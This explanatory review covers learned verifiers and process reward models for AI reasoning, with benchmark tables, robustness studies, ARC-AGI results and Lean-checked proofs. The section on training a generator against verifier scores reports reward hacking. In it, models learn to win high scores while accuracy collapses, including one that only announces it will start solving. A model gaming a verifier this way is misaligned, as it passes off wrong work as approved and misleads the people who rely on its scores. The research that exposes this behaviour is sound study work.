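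Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, varied g, the number of steps between checks. The verifier scores the partial solutions, and the search keeps the best and extends each by g − 1 steps without a check. The generator then writes several versions of the next step, and the verifier scores again. This is ordinary beam search when g is 1 and equivalent to best-of-N when g is the length of a whole solution.

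Scoring every paragraph wasted computation, because over half of the score changes across two steps were smaller than 1% of the score's range. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on MATH, checking every three steps reached about 88% accuracy with roughly a quarter of the computation that ordinary beam search needed to reach 87.5%. Checking every three steps also raised the best accuracy by about 4 points.

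The best interval between checks depended on the generator. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model without specialized math training did best on MATH with a check after every step, probably because it made mistakes sooner. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen math model did best with a check every two steps, and checking every four steps made it do worse. On the harder AIME problems, all three generators tended to do better with less frequent checks when they had medium or large budgets. Chen and colleagues suggest that these problems need a wider range of approaches, or that the PRM's step scores are less useful on them. With small budgets, frequent checks were usually the safer choice.

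## Unfamiliar problems, subjects and styles of solution

Learned verifiers usually get worse on harder problems and on solutions written in an unfamiliar style. Switching from mathematics to programming seems to hurt their performance less. The worst failures come from training a generator to get high scores from a verifier, because the generator then produces more and more of the solutions that the verifier scores too highly.

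### Harder problems

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests how well models find the first wrong step in a solution. Twelve open Qwen and Llama models wrote solutions to problems from four collections, and people with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked 3,400 of them. The table shows F1 scores, with the easiest problems on the left. The scores for the later Qwen PRM, which was trained on filtered labels, come from *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025).

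| Verifier | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd PRM | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Skywork PRM, 7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Qwen PRM, human labels (PRM800K) | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Later Qwen PRM, 7B | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that PRMs generalise poorly beyond GSM8K and MATH, the usual sources of their training problems. But the greater difficulty of other problems alone probably explains much of the decline. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, scored 26 points lower on Omni-MATH than on GSM8K, and the PRM trained on human labels scored 24 points lower. Yu and colleagues' search experiments also suggest that difficulty matters, since most of the loss on the hardest MATH problems occurred even when the verifier had trained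 on problems of that level.

The Skywork PRM lost 50 points, which looks more like a failure to generalise. However, its scores need a cutoff to separate right steps from wrong ones, and Zheng and colleagues chose the cutoff that worked best on GSM8K. A cutoff that suits school arithmetic may be badly wrong for Olympiad problems. A poor cutoff would matter less for ranking candidates.

The test also gets harder in ways that have little to do with the verifier's training. Wrong solutions averaged 5.3 steps on GSM8K and 8.6 on Omni-MATH, so the first error could be in more places. People struggled too, even with a reference solution. The first three readers all agreed on 66.7% of the wrong GSM8K solutions in the final dataset, but on only 47.8% of the wrong Omni-MATH solutions. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of all solutions, mostly because too few readers agreed.

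Rollout labels become less reliable as problems get harder, which weakens the obvious remedy of training on harder problems. Among solutions with right answers, the share containing a wrong step was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Many successful rollouts on Olympiad problems would therefore rest on faulty reasoning. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that a PRM trained on automatic pseudo-labels had a very low F1 on ProcessBench. The later Qwen PRM, which had far more step-level supervision, did best overall.

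The 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM's score on Hard2Verify was less than half its score on ProcessBench, but the two tests differ in several ways. Pandit and colleagues estimate that about 10% of ProcessBench problems are open-ended, compared with 78.5% of Hard2Verify problems. Hard2Verify's solutions also came from stronger models and were marked more strictly, so the PRM may have scored lower partly because it had learned a more lenient standard.

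Newer general-purpose models have trouble judging university-level proofs. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts mark 888 AI-written proofs of problems from undergraduate courses, doctoral exams and similar sources. In the last column, a model gets credit for rejecting a flawed proof only if its explanation agrees well enough with the experts' analysis.

| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Rejected for a sound reason |
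|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% |

Three of the five judges accepted more than half of the flawed proofs. For gpt-oss-120B, the harmonic mean of the first two columns is 55.0, compared with an equivalent score of 83.7 for whole solutions on Hard2Verify. Some of that gap exists because Kong and colleagues removed proofs that were trivial to judge and kept plausible ones on which a model's repeated verdicts disagreed.

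They also trained a 35-billion-parameter verifier on about 2,000 expert-marked proofs and 1,200 repaired ones. It accepted a proof only if it passed eight separate checks, and it scored 82.1 on held-out proofs, well above GPT-5.5. The training proofs were for the benchmark's own problems, so the result may not carry over to new problems.

### From mathematics to other subjects

Evidence on whether verifiers transfer to new subjects is mixed. Lightman and colleagues' MATH-trained PRM also worked in chemistry and physics. But Chi and Wang found that training on logic carried over only weakly to mathematics, and Lee and colleagues found that discriminative PRMs did no better than ORMs even when trained on 14 subjects.

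The most encouraging result concerns programming. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two PRMs from the same 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, one on mathematics and one on programming. They then used each PRM to choose among candidate programs on four coding benchmarks. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four benchmarks, with eight candidates per problem for the first two generators and four for QwQ.

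| Generator | Single attempt | Majority voting | PRM trained on mathematics | PRM trained on code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 54.1% | 55.4% | 60.0% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 60.8% | 62.8% | 65.2% | 64.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 65.5% | 65.2% |

The mathematics PRM won eight of the twelve individual comparisons, tied two and lost two. So training on code gave no advantage for judging code, at least with these data.

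The quality of the labels may have mattered more than the subject. The mathematics data included human labels from PRM800K, and a filter kept a step label only when several language models agreed on where the error was. For the code data, language models wrote and labeled the reasoning. The Qwen model had also seen a lot of code before either PRM was trained, so much of the knowledge needed to judge programs may have come from that earlier training. A smaller or more specialised base model might transfer less well.

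Chen, Wang and colleagues think that the PRM detects reasoning patterns common to both subjects. They compared how strongly different solutions activated a model's weights, and found that the mathematics and code solutions that PRMs selected were more alike (30.95 on their measure) than unselected ones (26.75). In one example, solutions that reconsidered a step got higher scores. This fits their explanation, but a PRM that merely gave higher scores to a certain writing style could produce the same result.

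Programming is also closer to mathematics than most subjects are. *Sailing by the Stars* describes a benchmark, MR-Ben, that extends tests of reasoning errors to physics, chemistry, medicine and biology. The experiment on code did not include those subjects.

### Solutions from reasoning models

A PRM trained on ordinary worked solutions may misjudge solutions from reasoning models, which include checks and revisions. Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, tested this with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM and seven generators, using greedy search with five options per step. The table shows accuracy first without and then with the PRM's guidance. MinervaMath is another set of quantitative problems.

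| Generator | Type | OlympiadBench | MATH | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-7B | Standard | 11 → 18.8% | 36 → 48.0% | 11 → 19.5% |
| Mathstral-7B | Standard | 17 → 24.6% | 40 → 54.6% | 11 → 16.2% |
| NuminaMath-7B | Standard | 19 → 21.6% | 43 → 52.2% | 10 → 14.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Standard | 30 → 36.4% | 66 → 68.8% | 24 → 25.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reasoning | 24 → 41.5% | 54 → 49.4% | 15 → 14.0% |
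| gpt-oss-20B | Reasoning | 47 → 46.1% | 72 → 70.0% | 15 → 14.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 51 → 48.4% | 74 → 72.8% | 34 → 29.8% |

The PRM helped every standard model on every test, but it lowered accuracy in eight of the nine results for reasoning models. Dontsov and colleagues report drops of up to 14% in relative terms, though no drop in the table exceeds five percentage points. In the ninth result, the distilled DeepSeek model gained 17.5 points on OlympiadBench, more than any standard model gained on any test. That gain doesn't fit their conclusion that the PRM consistently fails to help reasoning models.

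Qwen3's coverage on MATH with four attempts was only 75%, so it had little to gain from guidance. That could explain why guidance didn't help, but not why it made the results worse.

To find out what the PRM was responding to, Dontsov and colleagues sampled 12,000 steps from each generator and recorded the PRM's score for each step. The PRM is a language model that processes text in a series of 28 layers. For each layer, they trained a linear probe, a simple formula, to predict the final score from the numbers the layer produces. They measured the probes by R², the share of the variation in scores that a probe predicts.

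For standard models' steps, the probe's R² was near zero in the early layers and rose in the second half of the network, but for reasoning models' steps it was already above 0.6 at the second layer. Early layers mostly represent simple properties of the text, so Dontsov and colleagues infer that the PRM was scoring reasoning models' steps by their surface features. However, the probe only shows that the early layers contain information that predicts the score, and the PRM may not use that information to produce it.

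They then looked for specific features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. Theirs had 32,768 features, of which about 60 were active at a time. For each feature in layer 15, they compared its average activity on the two kinds of text:

preference = (activity on reasoning text) / (activity on reasoning text + activity on standard text)

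A preference of 0.5 means a feature is equally active on both. Fifty features scored consistently above 0.7 and passed a statistical test on separate comparisons. Ten of them responded to mathematical content, such as equations or words like "remainder". The other 40 responded to formatting, including spacing, punctuation and special characters.

This 80% is weaker and less direct evidence that the PRM relies on style than Dontsov and colleagues take it to be. They selected features for being more active on reasoning models' text, and formatting is one of the main ways that text differs. A PRM that checked the mathematics perfectly could still contain features that respond to line breaks. Dontsov and colleagues do not report switching off the 40 features to see whether the scores changed.

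They suggest that the problem is the thinking style rather than reinforcement learning in general, because DeepSeekMath went through reinforcement learning without learning to think at length and still benefited from the PRM. A related possibility, which Lee and colleagues also raised, is that the PRM gives reasoning models low scores for errors that they later correct.

The study covered one PRM and three reasoning models. Dontsov and colleagues had no access to the PRM's full training data, so they could not compare it directly with the reasoning models' text. They also did not test whether retraining the PRM on reasoning models' solutions would remove the problem.

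### Changes that should not affect the score

Another way to test for reliance on style is to alter a solution without changing its correctness. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) did this in *EST-PRM* with 4,687 solutions, about half of which contained a deliberate error. They padded solutions with redundant steps, reordered steps that didn't depend on each other, and added confident wording. The table shows the correlation between each verifier's scores and whether the solution was right, and how much the alterations changed it. The Llama model was an ordinary language model asked to judge the steps.

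| Verifier | Original correlation | Padding | Reordering | Confident wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd PRM | 0.381 | −0.128 | −0.152 | −0.011 |
| Qwen PRM, 7B | 0.434 | −0.089 | −0.035 | −0.015 |
| Skywork PRM | 0.412 | −0.048 | −0.115 | −0.020 |
| DeepSeek PRM | 0.395 | −0.093 | −0.049 | −0.010 |
| RLHFlow PRM | 0.100 | +0.059 | +0.014 | −0.002 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.340 | −0.010 | −0.014 | −0.006 |

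Confident wording had little effect on any verifier. Padding hurt the Qwen and DeepSeek PRMs most, and reordering hurt Math-Shepherd and Skywork most. The RLHFlow PRM appears robust only because its scores had little to do with correctness to begin with.

Shihab and colleagues model the damage as random noise. If a change adds noise that is unrelated to correctness or to the original scores, the correlation becomes

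new correlation = old correlation × σ / √(σ² + τ²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the original scores and τ that of the noise. Reordering cut Math-Shepherd's correlation from 0.381 to 0.229. On this model, the noise would have to be about 1.3 times as spread out as the scores themselves.

Some of the loss may be legitimate. In a reviewed sample of 500 altered solutions, 11.3% of the reordered ones were invalid, usually because a step came before something it depended on. The researchers removed these, but some invalid solutions probably remained among those nobody reviewed.

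The way a system combines step scores also affects whether padding raises the overall score. Padding raised the Qwen PRM's score by more than 10% in 47.6% of solutions. Shihab and colleagues analyse scores averaged over the steps, which rise when the added steps score above the average. The usual choice for the Qwen PRM is the minimum step score, which added steps can't raise in this way.

Tiwari and colleagues, who did use the minimum for the Qwen PRM, made some changes that should not affect the score and others that should lower it sharply. For example, the score should fall sharply if the cookie problem said that Beth baked five batches instead of four, because candidate A would then be wrong even though its text was the same. The table shows the average change in score.

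| Change | Should the score fall? | Qwen PRM, 7B | Skywork PRM, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | No | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | No | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | No | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Different numbers in the problem | Yes | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| An unfounded assumption in the reasoning | Yes | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| An unrelated problem | Yes | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| No problem at all | Yes | −0.07 | −0.20 |

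Rephrasing had little effect on either PRM's scores, as intended, but their responses to broken logic were much less consistent. Unfounded assumptions hardly changed the Skywork PRM's scores, and the Qwen PRM's scores stayed almost the same when the problem was removed from its input. Tiwari and colleagues write that when a solution was paired with an unrelated problem, Skywork reliably detected the mismatch and Qwen mostly missed it, but their averages show a larger drop in Qwen's score.

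A small drop is not always a failure. One of their examples adds the assumption that two numbers are greater than 20, which is unjustified but might not affect the rest of the calculation. A solution also often restates enough of the problem for a reader to judge it without seeing the problem itself.

These results may be compatible with Dontsov and colleagues' claim that the Qwen PRM responds to formatting, because the studies changed different things. Tiwari and colleagues changed the wording within steps but kept the familiar form of a worked solution. Shihab and colleagues added or moved whole steps, which had larger effects. Dontsov and colleagues compared worked solutions with long records of trial and error. A PRM could easily be robust to small changes in a familiar style and unreliable on an unfamiliar one. The feature analysis also doesn't show that formatting changed the scores.

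### Training a generator on the verifier's scores

Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME 2024 problems by reinforcement learning, with a PRM's score as the only reward. They summarise the outcome as scores above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, which combines two separate runs:

- With the small Skywork PRM, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%.
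- With the Qwen PRM, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The generator had stopped solving problems and only announced that it was about to start. The announcement contained no error, so a PRM that looks for the first error had nothing to mark down.

Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained model's solutions to AIME 2025 problems to see how much of the Skywork run's improvement was stylistic. The original model averaged 0.246 and the trained model 0.641, but rephrasing lowered the trained model's average to 0.472. They attribute this drop of 0.169, or 43% of the gain, to style. The other 57% can't have come mainly from better mathematics, because accuracy on the training problems had barely improved.

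Rephrasing barely changed the larger Skywork PRM's scores for ordinary solutions, but it removed much of this gain. A PRM can therefore pass a robustness test on ordinary solutions and still be vulnerable to a generator trained on its scores. The experiment was an extreme case, though, because AIME was very hard for such a small model and the reward did not depend on the answer. In *PRIME*, by contrast, a generator improved when its reward required approval of both the reasoning and the answer.

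Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when the reward rises while correctness falls. They assume a verifier that accepts every correct solution and some wrong ones. Let p be the share of solutions it accepts and q the share of those that are wrong, so the share of all solutions that are correct is p(1 − q). As p rises during training, correctness falls whenever

p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p)

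Suppose training raises the acceptance rate from 40% to 60% and the share of accepted solutions that are wrong from 20% to 60%. The reward rises by half, but the share of all solutions that are both accepted and correct falls from 32% to 24%.

Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record can't show whether the solutions the verifier accepts are right, because the verifier gives them the same rewards either way. Someone has to check correctness separately, as Tiwari and colleagues did with an answer key.

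A more accurate verifier reduces the problem. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) trained a small Qwen model to answer medical and scientific questions. A language model rewarded it for each checklist item its answers satisfied. Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured how many of the newly credited items a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected.

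| Verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, a growing share of the credit the model learned from was undeserved. The model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. With gpt-oss-120B as the verifier, the score was still improving at the end. The panel's judgments can be wrong, but the HealthBench result suggests that the difference between the verifiers was real. Even with the better verifier, judges who didn't use the checklist preferred the model's answers from before training, so the checklist was also missing things that mattered.

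### Generous errors and harsh errors

A verifier can err by scoring bad work too high or good work too low. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, tested which error does more harm, using a task where a program can compute the true quality of every answer. The generator, a 4-billion-parameter model, had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action, citing the features that decided the outcome. The researchers trained it against different flawed verifiers. Before training, its answers had a true quality of 0.731. Where the table has two figures, they come from two runs.

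| Verifier | Direction of its errors | True quality after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Ignores irrelevant features if the cited ones are sufficient | Generous | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Ignores irrelevant features if no relevant one is missing | Generous | 0.692 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | Harsh | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | Harsh | 0.678, 0.648 |
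| Misreads 30% of features at random | Harsh | 0.641 |
| Language model as judge | Slightly harsh | 0.865 |

Under the first generous verifier, the model learned to cite nearly everything. In one run, the verifier's average score reached 0.940 while true quality fell to 0.667. The model could not exploit the harsh verifiers this way, but they wasted some of the training by marking down good explanations.

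Heavy random noise did about as much total damage as generosity. The difference appears when Arunkumar and colleagues adjust for how often a verifier gets the ranking wrong. They found that

damage ≈ β × s × u

where s is the chance that the verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, and u is the share of training steps in which the scores differed enough to teach the model anything. The constant β was 1.81 for generous verifiers and 0.77 for harsh ones. With s = 0.2 and u = 0.5, a generous verifier would cost about 0.18 in true quality and a harsh one about 0.08.

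This matters because many PRMs are generous, including Math-Shepherd and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM.

In ten further runs, which varied the software and settings and added a second model, the effect had the same direction but was smaller. The first generous verifier left the model worse than exact training did in all ten runs, and clearly worse in seven, but the loss was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with about 0.22 originally. Across the repeated experiments, generous errors did 3.2 times as much damage as harsh ones (uncertainty range 1.0 to 10.5). No model was larger than 4 billion parameters, and all the training used one kind of task. Arunkumar and colleagues also cite work by Mitsuhashi and colleagues on GSM8K, in which randomly rejecting correct answers did more harm than randomly accepting wrong ones. Generous errors may therefore be more harmful than harsh ones mainly when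 they are systematic, because a generator can then learn to exploit them.

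## Learned judgement compared with real tests

In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (December 2024), François Chollet argued that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 might go wrong on unfamiliar tasks because only another model could judge its reasoning. The article analyses o3's performance on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles Chollet created in 2019.

Each puzzle has a new input and a few worked examples, which are pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to the new input. Half of the puzzles have three examples or fewer (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). Every puzzle follows a different rule, so nobody should be able to prepare for a particular one.

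A preview version of o3 solved 75.7% of 100 private puzzles with six samples per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024. GPT-4o had reached 5%. Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough, so his argument was about what might limit such a system, not a failure he had seen.

### Chollet's argument

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. o3 solves a puzzle by searching through many possible chains of reasoning, each of which works like a program written in ordinary language.
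2. A computer can't execute such a program and check the result against the task, as it could with code.
3. Another model therefore has to judge how good each chain is.
4. Nothing ties that judgement to a real result, so it may be wrong on tasks unlike those in the judge's training.
5. So the search may choose bad reasoning on unfamiliar tasks.

Chollet was openly guessing about how o3 worked when he wrote that the search was "presumably guided by some kind of evaluator model". OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the preview on 75% of the public training puzzles and that the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different version. Neither fact shows whether an evaluator chose among the samples. OpenAI researchers later told Scientific American about using reinforcement learning and hours of thinking time to solve olympiad problems, but that was another model.

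Simpler mechanisms could also explain o3's scores. The system could have taken a majority vote, which needs no evaluator. Each chain could also have included its own checks and corrections, as DeepSeek-R1's solutions do.

Even if Chollet was wrong about o3, the argument applies to any system that uses a learned verifier to choose among solutions it can't test. The experiments on harder problems and unfamiliar styles of solution support the fourth premise. They also show that verifiers can remain useful outside their training data. For example, a PRM trained on mathematics helped to select computer programs. Chollet claimed only that the evaluation "might go wrong", which is consistent with both findings.

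Chollet contrasted o3 with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. AlphaZero also used a trained network to score positions, but the rules determined the result of every game, and those results corrected the network. Chollet thought o3 lacked this kind of correction and depended on reasoning that human experts had written and labeled. DeepSeek-R1 later showed that a model could learn to reason mostly from automatic checks of final answers.

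### Running a rule on the worked examples

Suppose a puzzle uses rows of three cells, where 0 is an empty cell and the other numbers are colours. (The puzzle is invented and much simpler than a real one.) One example turns 3 0 0 into 0 0 3, and another turns 5 0 0 into 0 0 5. The new input is 4 7 0. A system could write each of these rules as a short program and run it:

| Proposed rule | Output for 3 0 0 | Output for 5 0 0 | Passes both examples | Output for 4 7 0 |
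|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the first two cells | 0 3 0 | 0 5 0 | No | 7 4 0 |
| Reverse the row | 0 0 3 | 0 0 5 | Yes | 0 7 4 |
| Slide the colours to the right-hand end | 0 0 3 | 0 0 5 | Yes | 0 4 7 |
| Find the input among the examples and copy its output | 0 0 3 | 0 0 5 | Yes | None |

Running the programs rules out the swap, however sensible its description sounds. On a real puzzle, a wrong program is very unlikely to pass by luck, because its output has to match exactly and even a 3-by-3 grid with ten possible values per cell can be filled in a billion ways.

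But the examples can't distinguish reversing from sliding. ARC-AGI allows two attempts, so a solver could submit both answers here, but a third plausible rule would force it to choose. The copying rule also passes, although it is useless on any new input. A search through enough programs will find many that fit the examples but fail on the new input. So over-optimisation can also happen with a real test if it has only a few examples.

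Rules written in words can go through much the same test. Chollet and colleagues describe two systems from 2025 that proposed rules, checked them and revised them until one gave the right output for every worked example. Pang's system wrote its rules in Python, while Berman's wrote them in ordinary language.

Berman's system shows that Chollet's third premise doesn't follow from the second. A language model can apply a written rule to an example, and a simple program can compare the resulting grid with the known output. This test is less exact than running code, because the model may misapply a good rule or fill in the gaps in a vague one. But the known output is part of the puzzle, so the comparison doesn't rely on another model's score. A learned verifier is much harder to avoid when a task has no known outputs, as with most mathematical proofs.

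### What the ARC-AGI scores show

Chollet and colleagues call this cycle of revision and feedback a refinement loop, and they treat it as the main theme of AI progress in 2025. The loop can revise a neural network's weights instead of a program. The top contest entries of 2024 and 2025 adjusted weights to fit each new puzzle's examples. A system called CompressARC trained a tiny network from scratch on each puzzle, with no other data, and solved 20% of an ARC-AGI-1 test set. The worked examples provided the feedback in these cases as well.

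The report also lists loops in which "a verifier model" gives feedback on a chain of reasoning, so Chollet and his co-authors don't treat learned feedback as impossible. But they write that AI could reliably automate a type of task only if the model's training covered enough of the relevant knowledge and the task provided "a verifiable feedback signal".

One example compares the same model with and without a refinement loop. Gemini 3 Pro alone scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles in the same format as ARC-AGI-1, at a cost of $0.81 per puzzle. With a loop built by the company Poetiq, it scored 54% at $31 per puzzle. The loop raised the score but cost about 38 times as much, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of better feedback from that of more computation.

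Scores have since risen far above those levels. Four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in the 2026 contest, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. A newer version, ARC-AGI-3, puts the solver in an interactive environment without telling it the rules or the goal. Scores on this test can vary with the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and can store its notes. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness, according to Constantin (2026) in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*.

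| Date | System | Benchmark | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 samples | ARC-AGI-1 | 87.5% |
| November 2025 | NVARC, contest winner | ARC-AGI-2 | 24.0% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's loop | ARC-AGI-2 | 54% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's harness | ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | Fields Model, contest winner | ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% |
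| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, special adapter | ARC-AGI-3 | 100% |

(The contest entries and the commercial models worked under different rules and budgets, and not all the ARC-AGI-2 scores come from the same puzzles.)

These scores show that AI systems can solve unfamiliar puzzles. They are much weaker evidence about whether a learned verifier can replace a real test, because ARC-AGI supplies real feedback. Versions 1 and 2 include worked examples with known outputs, and in version 3 the environment responds to each action. A system can do very well by using that feedback.

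The o3 result is a little more informative. Accuracy rose by 12 points when the number of samples increased from six to 1,024, so the method that chose the answers did not break down with many candidates. If a learned evaluator chose them, it handled new puzzles reasonably well, but if the system used a vote, the result is no evidence about learned evaluators. Even with 1,024 samples, o3 still failed to solve about 9% of the public puzzles, which people find straightforward.

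### One generator and two judges

A fairer comparison keeps the generator fixed and changes only the judge. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) did this with GPT-4 in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks*. GPT-4 proposed an answer, a judge commented on it, and GPT-4 tried again if the judge rejected it. The judge was GPT-4 itself in one version and an exact checker in the other.

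The tasks were the Game of 24, planning problems, and graph colouring, in which connected points must have different colours. A program can easily check a proposed solution to any of them. For a colouring, it only has to compare the colours at the two ends of every connection.

GPT-4's performance often got much worse when it criticised its own answers, and improved substantially with the exact checker. Detailed feedback mattered little, since most of the benefit remained when the checker only made GPT-4 try again after a wrong answer. A judge that rejects correct answers can be worse than no judge, because the generator replaces a good answer with a worse one.

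GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over to current models. Lu and colleagues' later tests of 21 models also found that models gained least from judging their own solutions, but DeepSeekMath-V2 shows that training can improve this self-judgement.

### Research proofs that people had to check

Research mathematics is harder to test because most problems have no worked examples to run. A program can sometimes check a counterexample to a statement about all numbers, but if a model claims that the statement is true, somebody has to check the proof. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, a benchmark of unsolved problems, uses only problems whose solutions a program can verify, because Epoch doesn't trust AI systems to evaluate written proofs of advanced results.

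In First Proof, a challenge from early 2026, AI systems had to produce proofs for ten research-level problems that the organisers had already solved. OpenAI judged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that at least five of its model's ten attempts had a high chance of being correct. It had also thought the model's proof of problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and analysis by other mathematicians.

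People helped throughout, so this isn't a clean test of a learned verifier. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested retrying a promising strategy, and for some problems they chose the best of several attempts. They also passed proofs between the model and ChatGPT for checking and editing, and asked for clearer explanations after experts had commented. The mistake in problem 2 got past this mix of human and machine judgement. The organisers' knowledge of the problem helped to expose it, but that help wouldn't be available for an unsolved problem.

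In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts of proofs, covering 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given an internal model. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, so most of the results depended on a general proof.

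The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two relied on a construction with the same error. OpenAI also revised 14 others, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to a corrected citation. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he expected people to find more errors.

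OpenAI had warned readers that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", meaning results without a machine-checkable proof, in a notice quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to the computer science results. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, doesn't explain how the company screened the manuscripts. The withdrawals therefore show that a wrong proof was published, but not whether a learned verifier had approved it.

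Three of the 722 manuscripts were withdrawn, a rate of 0.4%. This rate counts only errors that somebody found within a day, so it is not an estimate of how many of the manuscripts are wrong.

### What a check in Lean certifies

Many of the October manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. A formal proof breaks the argument into steps small enough for the computer to verify mechanically. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, writes in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena, that none of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code.

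That fact alone is weak evidence for the value of Lean. The withdrawals came from one sign error, and between 55% and 60% of the manuscripts had no Lean code. Even if Lean checking made no difference, a single error would probably have turned up in a paper without it. The better reason to trust Lean is that it rejects a proof with a wrong sign in an essential step.

Estimates of how many results have Lean code range from about a third to around 45%. Buzzard gives "around 45%" of the 722 papers, or about 325, but he also refers to 290 theorems with code, which is 40% of 722. He may be counting papers in one case and theorems in the other, since more than one paper can depend on the same theorem. Leech and colleagues give 42% for results with a complete certificate, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gives about a third.

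A paper can also come with Lean code that doesn't prove its main theorem. Buzzard counts about 38 of the 290 cases (13%) in which the code doesn't even state the theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. Its Lean code proves a corollary, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement but not the headline result. OpenAI never claimed that these files proved the main theorems, and Buzzard thinks it published some of them before they were complete.

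Even when the code does state a main theorem, someone has to check that it is the right one. Buzzard gives this attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

The statement looks right but is false, because the natural numbers in Lean include 0, and setting a, b and c to 0 gives 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will accept the statement as properly written but will never accept a proof of it.

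A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous. If someone wrote the condition as "n ≥ 3 and n < 3", no number would satisfy it, so the theorem would be trivially true and Lean would accept a proof. Lean's kernel, which checks proofs, guarantees only that the proof establishes the statement written in the code. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, by noze, explains that an error in translating the statement can produce a theorem that is "true and off target".

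The cookie problem needed the same kind of translation before a program could check its answers. Formal checking limits the need for judgement to the statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof.

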